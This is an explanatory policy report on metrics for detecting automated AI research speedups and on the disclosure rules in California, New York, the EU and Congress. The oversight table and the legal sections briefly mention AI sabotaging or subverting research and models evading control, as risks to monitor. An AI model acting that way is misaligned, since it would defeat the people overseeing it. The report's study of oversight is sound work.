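In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation and its effects. They sort the metrics by how a lab would collect them, but the table groups them by what they describe.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the lab divides its computing; computing's share of research spending |
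| Research process | Researchers' use of time; staff views on AI and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; what AI may do without human approval |
| Results | AI's performance on research tasks; AI compared with people and with human-AI teams; computing needed to reach a fixed score |
| Oversight | Whether the lab would catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behavior; defects in AI-made work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

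The oversight metrics help show whether people still control the research, though they don't measure its speed. For example, it would be worrying if AI played a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work became more common.

Some simpler metrics could mislead. The number of researchers might rise during a takeoff, because researchers become more valuable while some tasks still require them. A list of what AI may do without approval could change early, since a lab has to let agents start large training runs before it can rely on them for that work. But the list may not match practice if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

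### Spending, time and efficiency

Computing's share of research spending, which economists would call the capital share, is one of the easiest metrics to produce:

capital share = research computing costs / all research costs × 100.

Companies already record their computing and staff costs for budgets and taxes. As AI takes over work from people, the share of research spending that goes to computing, called the capital share, should rise. Suppose a lab spends $9 billion a year on research computing and $1 billion on staff, a capital share of 90%. If AI lets it halve its staff costs, the share rises to about 95%. But the share would also rise to about 95% if the lab kept all its staff and doubled its spending on computing to train bigger models. Higher chip prices or wasted computing would raise it too.

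The capital share would also move late, if at all. In a software-only takeoff, a lab might keep the same researchers and chips, so the share would stay at 90%. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how the lab divides its computing, especially between its own agents and its customers. The company may simply be expanding if both uses grow together, but automation is a more likely reason if computing for internal agents grows much faster.

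Researchers' use of time could change within weeks of a new model's arrival. A lab could measure this with software that classifies what is on each researcher's screen, then report the average share of time spent on each activity. During a takeoff, researchers would probably spend less time writing code and running experiments, and more time instructing AI and checking its work. But new company priorities could also change how researchers spend their time, and the software would miss any thinking they did away from the computer.

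Time use is also hard to convert into speed. In Kwa's model, a nearly threefold uplift is compatible with researchers spending either 17% or 83% of their time on coding. A lab that knew both its staff's coding time and their output could rule out some of these possibilities.

The computing needed to reach a fixed score is a more direct measure of progress. If a lab needs half as much computing as a year ago to train a model to the same score, its training efficiency has doubled. To calculate this, the lab compares models it trained with different amounts of computing, and may have to train some extra ones. A takeoff should produce large efficiency gains that continue from one measurement to the next, and the lab could see them before releasing a model.

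Efficiency can also rise without new discoveries, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer and an older design, in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A lab that only made its training runs bigger could therefore appear to have found a better algorithm. Efficiency is also a poor guide to the best score a lab can achieve. Reaching 50% on a benchmark could come to take much less compute while the best models remained at 75%.

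Even an accurate measure of the share of research that is automated could rise only slightly while research accelerated sharply, because the work left to people limits the overall speed. Raising that share from 95% to 99% would increase the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times.

### Asking staff how much AI helps

A lab can survey its staff easily and often, but the answers depend on whether it asks about the speed or the value of their work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimate of the increase in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The gap is probably there because AI makes it easy to do extra work that adds little. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, but respondents find it harder to estimate.

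Respondents probably overestimated the value too, as people did in METR's early 2025 trial. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value, found public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

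METR recommends that AI companies define uplift carefully and survey managers about it, since managers may judge their teams' output more soberly than the researchers do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside group should ideally run the surveys, using a standard method across companies.

### Why METR's developer trial became unreliable

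A randomized trial can measure how AI affects people's speed without relying on their guesses. In METR's trials, software developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first trial, AI slowed the developers down, plausibly by between 2% and 39%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. This time AI appeared to save the returning developers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. In February, METR (2026) said it no longer trusted the method because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

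Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR didn't allow AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to eight hours each and the other four to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 52, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer withholds from the trial the four tasks on which AI helps most, the measured speedup will be only 1.25.

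This bias makes such a trial particularly bad at detecting a takeoff. As AI improves, more people will refuse to work without it and withhold more tasks, so the trial will miss more of the gain. By contrast, a survey that always gave twice the true uplift would still show correctly how fast uplift was growing.

METR has since tried a design in which participants don't have to give up AI and can't choose an easier task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speedup. But this result compares two models and doesn't measure the total uplift from AI. The task also had a clear numerical score, and AI tends to do well on such tasks.

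### Counting output

A lab can also estimate uplift from what its staff produce, as Kwa did with Anthropic's code. METR (2026) tried a related method on seven of its own technical staff, using records of their January 2026 work with the coding agent Claude Code. It estimated that AI sped up the assisted tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher who did the analysis thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower, partly because people use agents for the tasks where agents save the most time.

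| Method | Main problem | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | People misjudge how they would have done without AI | Too high |
| Trial with and without AI | People avoid working without AI where it helps most | Too low |
| Output count | AI makes low-value work cheap to produce | Too high |

A lab that used surveys, counts and repeated fixed-task trials could at least get a plausible range for the speedup. If the survey results and counts rose while the trials showed no improvement between models, the lab would have reason to doubt that research was accelerating.

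### A quarterly disclosure from an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Larkspur publishes five numbers every quarter. It measures computing in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,100 | 1,150 |
| Computing for experiments | 500 | 550 | 600 | 650 |
| Computing for internal agents | 10 | 20 | 45 | 100 |
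| Staff time spent directing or checking AI | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Doublings of training efficiency | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

At the first quarter's pace of algorithmic progress, Larkspur would need about a third as much computing power after a year to train a model to the same score. By the fourth quarter, its algorithms are improving 2.25 times as fast. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, overall progress is about 1.6 times as fast.

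To find out why, a reader can use a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies to Anthropic. The pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

Research labor is the number of staff multiplied by their productivity, which includes any help from AI. By the fourth quarter, Larkspur has 15% more staff and 30% more computing for experiments, which alone would make progress 1.22 times as fast. The rest of the speedup implies that each researcher is about 3.1 times as productive as in the first quarter. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the second quarter and 1.9 for the third. Productivity is growing faster each quarter, as it would early in a takeoff.

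Larkspur could have reached the same pace in other ways, but its figures would have looked very different.

| Fourth quarter | Actual figures | Hiring alone | Computing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 1,150 | 4,370 | 1,000 |
| Computing for experiments | 650 | 500 | 3,030 |
| Productivity compared with first quarter | 3.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doublings of training efficiency | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

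After a single lucky discovery, by contrast, efficiency would jump in one quarter and then improve at its old pace. The figures for agents and staff time help identify the cause of a speedup. If productivity had tripled while staff hardly used AI, better managers or more talented recruits would be a more likely explanation than AI.

But if Larkspur's pace could be 20% higher or lower than reported, productivity in the second quarter could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.8 times the first quarter's, so it might not have risen at all. In the third quarter the range is 1.3 to 2.6, so a careful reader would recognize the speedup only after that quarter.

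The lab also has to define what doubling progress means. Kwa guesses in a 2026 METR note that an uplift of about 3.5 would double a lab's pace, whereas Cotra's figure is about ten. Much of the difference comes from what they count as progress. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 3.5 doubles progress in algorithms, while Cotra's figure is for doubling all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs.

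Figures like Larkspur's would help settle a dispute over METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speedup. Tadepalli argues that if AI made the researchers more productive, Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments. Counting that computing separately brings AI's share below half. But if Anthropic added the computing only because AI had given it more ideas to test, someone could reasonably credit AI with the resulting gains too.

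### How metrics lose their meaning

A lab could hide a speedup by changing how it categorizes its computing. If Larkspur counted some of its customer computing as research and reported 1,300 instead of 650 for the fourth quarter, the estimated rise in productivity would fall from 3.1-fold to 1.7-fold. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and suggest that outside groups check or collect the figures.

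Staff can distort a metric without meaning to deceive anyone. If managers praise heavy use of AI, people may run agents just to be seen using them. A metric can also get too close to its maximum to show much further progress. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of its research work, so that figure can rise by less than ten percentage points, however much the AI improves.

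### Deciding in advance when to act

A lab that publishes a metric without saying what it will do at a given level can always find a reason to wait. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that Chan and colleagues propose metrics without saying what level would indicate too much risk. It adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed limits that would take effect when its published automation metrics reach a certain value. Anthropic does have a threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it applies to the overall pace of progress.

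A preset level also has to allow for error. Suppose Larkspur had promised to call in outside reviewers once productivity doubled. Its third-quarter estimate is 1.9, so it could wait another three months, when the estimate is 3.1. If it had promised to act when the top of the plausible range reached two, it would have called the reviewers a quarter earlier, but such a rule would also cause more false alarms.

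Some researchers doubt that any single number would reveal a speedup. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion people are worried about. For example, a lab could stay below a limit on agent use while a few well-directed agents transformed its research.

### Testing whether people understand the work

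Bodkin and colleagues propose a different trigger, which is when staff can no longer explain the research they are responsible for. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses a recent piece of the lab's work, such as a change to how it trains its models. The people responsible get short notice and then answer questions for perhaps 90 minutes, as in a thesis defense. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions for them.

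The team needs to understand the design, the code and the decisions behind them thoroughly, and the results well. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. One person doesn't have to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer for each important part. If the team fails, the lab pauses releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team has fixed the problem. A department that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and could have to withdraw earlier releases.

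The auditors would check only a sample. If a fraction f of the lab's work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. But 17 audits every three months could still reveal a large change in the failure rate. They would find three or more failures about 5% of the time if 5% of the work would fail, and 84% of the time if 25% would.

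A rising failure rate would suggest that AI was producing work faster than people could follow it. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of this in public AI software projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on code with detectable AI use, and to 46% on other code. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or the code may have needed less correction.

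The audits would show whether the staff could still explain to anyone else what was happening, which Larkspur's five numbers can't show. They would not measure the pace of research, since a team could fail through carelessness while working at its usual speed, or pass during a large speedup by being careful. The audits might also slow a takeoff, because the lab could use AI's work only as fast as its people could learn to understand it.

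That burden gives labs in a race a reason to weaken the audits, and evaluators who depend on a lab for access may hesitate to fail its teams. No lab has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which a failed audit would not stop any work.

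## Who must be told under laws, audits and company promises

A lab could take all of these measurements and keep the results to itself. As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the United States or the EU requires a company to tell anyone that its research has sped up. California requires large developers to send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. But these summaries don't cover the pace of research, and the public can't read them.

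### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's Abilene site could perform that many in about a day and a half at the rate assumed earlier. Most of the bill's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

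The revenue condition spares small companies the cost of complying, but it could also exempt a lab that keeps all its models internal, as Safe Superintelligence may do. Such a company could go through an entire takeoff without qualifying as a large frontier developer, unless an affiliate brought in enough revenue.

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a new model available to others has to publish a report summarizing the model's catastrophic risks. Internal use doesn't require that report, but the company has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. They are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them.

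The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model evading control. Faster research isn't on the list. A company might say it makes such incidents more likely, but it doesn't have to.

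The public sees only the company's safety framework, which describes how it manages these risks, including those from internal use. Legislators had considered more openness. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill with a provision on publishing internal-use assessments. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments made the assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For comparison, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

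### What New York adds

New York's RAISE Act uses much of the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to a law firm's guide for companies, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The final text of New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives officials somewhat more power than California's SB 53. A company that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, and DWT advises companies to consider asking for it. The office may also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. SB 53 expressly lets California officials share incident reports and employees' warnings, but that provision doesn't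 mention internal-use summaries.

Large developers also have to register. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened in November, with a deadline of January 1. Companies must give their addresses, major owners and contacts, but don't have to list their internal models.

The office's authority to write rules may be the most useful power for detecting a takeoff. The law lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might be able to ask companies for their pace of research without a new law, though a company could argue in court that this went beyond the act's purpose.

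The office may not have the staff to use that power soon. It got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Both state laws could also face federal challenges, because President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

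Illinois has gone further with an AI safety law that requires annual independent audits of large developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), and it takes effect in 2027. An auditor inside a lab might notice that research had sped up, but the next audit could be almost a year away.

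### What the EU requires

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2, 2025. The AI Act sets the duties, and a Code of Practice describes how companies that sign it can meet them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that the Act is unclear about internal use. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's "own use". A model still in development that already helps design its successor could fall under both provisions.

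The Code applies throughout a model's life, including before release. Companies that sign it must have a safety framework, assess their models during development and report serious incidents even if they never release the model involved. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's procedures, and the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

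Article 52 of the Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes a certain amount of computation. Such a notice could reveal that a large new model existed, but not how quickly the company was improving its models. A company that never planned to sell the model in Europe could argue that the duty didn't apply.

| | California | New York | EU |
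|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force |
| What triggers a report on internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from it | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from it | Unclear for models that stay internal |
| Content | Summary of the assessment | Summary of the assessment | General description of safety procedures |
| Timing | Every three months, or a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state accepts | When the company adopts or updates its framework |
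| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | Safety framework | Safety framework and a list of developers | Summaries, if needed to reduce serious risks |

### Why internal models escape oversight

Kwon and Casper trace the weaknesses of these laws to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing something and then sells it. Internal models don't fit that sequence, because staff may start by experimenting with a model and gradually come to depend on it, with no single day on which the company deploys it. Both state laws require a company to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively".

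An internal model can also change faster than the company reports the changes. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it on new data every day in February and connects it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company could judge each change too small to report. The European Code requires new assessments after significant changes, but it also lets the company decide which changes are significant.

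The hardest problem is that regulators don't know which internal models exist. They could ask for more documents, but they first need a reason to ask and some idea of what to ask for. They can learn about a released model from reviews, complaints and outside tests, none of which they have for an internal one. State AI officials get only a company's summary and have no independent way to check it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with US nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants.

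The state laws require a company to summarize "any" assessment it makes of internal risks, so a company that makes fewer assessments has less to report. The company must follow the procedures in its published framework, which limits how much it can avoid assessing, but it also writes that framework.

### If research tripled in speed without a release

Suppose research at a lab covered by all of these laws starts to speed up on February 1, 2027, and is three times as fast by April 1. The lab has released nothing new, nobody has been hurt, and no model has escaped or deceived the company.

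| Who | What the lab would have to provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York officials | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | By July 1 on a three-month schedule |
| EU officials | Nothing because of the speedup itself | No deadline |
| Auditors under Illinois law | Whatever the yearly safety audit covers | Possibly not until 2028 |
| Shareholders, if the company is listed | Material changes to its risk warnings | Next quarterly report, normally by mid-May |
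| General public | Nothing specific to the speedup | No deadline |

The state summaries might arrive soon after April 1, but if the company had sent its last ones just before that date, the next would be due around July 1. If the pace rose evenly during February and March, the lab would by July 1 have made as much progress in five months as it used to make in 13. In the summaries, the company could still truthfully describe the risk of a catastrophe as low and leave out the pace of its research. The laws' shorter deadlines for incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, wouldn't apply because a speedup isn't an incident.

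The public might learn of a takeoff sooner through securities law than through any of the AI laws. Anthropic is now a listed company, so its public quarterly reports must mention material changes in the risks to its business. But it has already warned investors about dramatic acceleration, and might decide that this warning covers a tripling.

A company's own promises could fill part of the gap. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, so a tripling that plausibly came from AI would be well past it. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, so the state could enforce a promise in that framework to announce a speedup within a month. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would have good reason to be suspicious if a lab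 dropped such a promise while its rivals kept theirs.

### Reports to the public

METR argues that the public should know how labs handle powerful models before release because the public bears some of the risk. It wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before most staff use a model, and to publish policies on when they will train larger models and disclose dangerous abilities. Disclosure would also give people time to prepare. For example, people who know AI can produce a realistic photograph of any scene can be more skeptical of photographs.

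These proposals cover what models can do and how companies control them. To reveal a takeoff, companies would also have to report how fast their models are improving, perhaps in a few quarterly figures like those for the invented lab Larkspur.

Critics worry that such reports would help rivals and foreign states. METR accepts that openness can conflict with security, since thieves are less likely to target a model they don't know about. A company that reports its research is three times as fast gives rivals no method to copy, but it reveals that such a speedup is possible and which company to spy on. A single figure would be much less useful than the MAUD report was to Soviet physicists, though it might persuade a government to spend more on AI.

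One answer is to publish later. METR compares this to the practice of security researchers, who don't necessarily announce a software flaw as soon as they find it. Delay works well for a dangerous ability because the lab and others can prepare defenses in the meantime, but less well for a speedup, which may keep growing while the public waits.

Companies could also combine their figures and publish only the average speedup. If one of three labs tripled its pace and the others didn't change, the average would be about 1.7 times. The public would learn promptly that something had changed, and no rival would know which lab to copy, but readers might mistake a takeoff at one company for a modest improvement across the industry.

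Another possibility is to publish ranges, such as "below 1.5", "1.5 to 3" and "above 3". This would reveal less about each company, but a lab could go from 1.6 to 2.9 without its published range changing.

### Confidential reports to government

Confidential reports avoid some of these problems, and companies may be more candid in them. In its private risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its research might already be twice as fast, but the public version left this out. Kwon and Casper suggest building on California's quarterly summaries by requiring the underlying test data and an explanation of the methods. Officials would also need procedures for responding to reports that reached a certain level of concern.

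The rules would have to specify which internal models they cover. Kwon and Casper discuss basing this on what a model does, such as whether it does work the company relies on. That would target the right models, but regulators would depend on the company's description of its own work. The rules could instead apply once a model had used a set amount of computation inside the company. This is easier to check but may be a poor measure of risk. OpenAI's use of research agents in August 2026 came to less than 1% of its computing bill, so a threshold based on the company's total computing could miss the work that matters most.

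A duty to report could also discourage companies from measuring their progress. The simplest remedy is to require the measurement itself, for example by making every large company calculate its training efficiency each quarter. But companies might then tune their work to that measure, or the measure might become outdated before officials replaced it.

Kwon and Casper also suggest offering protection from some lawsuits, or faster regulatory approval, to companies that disclose more than the minimum. Legal protection would make it harder to hold a company responsible for harm it had disclosed. They also expect the companies that already favor openness to accept the offer and those taking the biggest risks to decline it.

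False alarms are a further concern, because estimates of research speed are so uncertain. Suppose five labs must alert the government whenever their estimated speedup passes two, and each quarterly estimate has a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the labs had to report only after two such estimates in a row, the chance would fall to about 4%, assuming independent errors. But officials would hear about a real speedup three months later.

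A tiered system would reduce this drawback. Officials could get the first alert in confidence and start asking questions, and the public could hear if the next estimate confirmed it. Voters would still learn three months later than officials, and would have to trust them to act in the meantime.

Several governments may also need the same information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states with few AI specialists, though every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

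### Outside evaluators and limits on redaction

An outside evaluator can give the public an independent conclusion without publishing all the evidence. The weakness of METR's 2026 studies was that the companies decided what METR could see and, in its study of Anthropic's research pace, what it could print. California's rule on redactions covers only the documents that companies must publish themselves. A company that redacts one of these documents must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

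Legislators could extend that rule to outside assessments and protect a few findings from redaction. These might include the estimated speedup, how uncertain it is, how much of it the evaluator attributes to AI, and whether the withheld evidence supports the published conclusion. Anthropic let METR publish its main estimates, but nothing required Anthropic to do so. A government expert could also read the full report and state publicly whether the redactions were justified.

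A lab may refuse to let evaluators in if it can't control the final report. Governments could make assessments compulsory, as Illinois has done for audits of safety practices, but staff may speak less freely to an auditor required by law than to one their employer invited. That would matter for assessments like METR's, which relied on interviews as well as data.

An outside evaluation would cost a lab little. METR's study of Anthropic took just over half a year of one person's work. Even at $500,000 a year, that labor would cost about $265,000. It would be harder to find enough evaluators who understand frontier research and have no ties to the companies.

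### Congress

A congressional committee can subpoena documents or require executives to testify. It could, for example, ask Anthropic for the full version of METR's report, because the published one shows that important evidence is missing. Without a lead like that, a committee would struggle as much as any other regulator to know what to request. A company can also spend months negotiating over a subpoena or fighting it in court. The committee could read trade secrets in a closed session to keep them from rivals, but the public would then have to rely on its members' account of them.

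The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the Department of Energy much deeper access, requiring developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But Kwon and Casper point out that the main penalty is a ban on releasing a model, which would do little to deter a company that wants to keep the model internal. Officials would also have to know about the model before they could ask for it. In the test case, the lab wouldn't have to report the tripling unless someone asked.

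Anthropic has been promoting a bill of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft that Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine labs and their models. Labs could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

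The draft's list of risks covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, but not faster research, so an evaluator who discovered the tripling wouldn't have to report it unless it created one of those dangers. The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also override some state AI laws. If those laws included the California and New York provisions on internal use, officials there would no longer receive the quarterly summaries.

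Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, and fears that passing a weak law now would make it harder to pass a stronger one later (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
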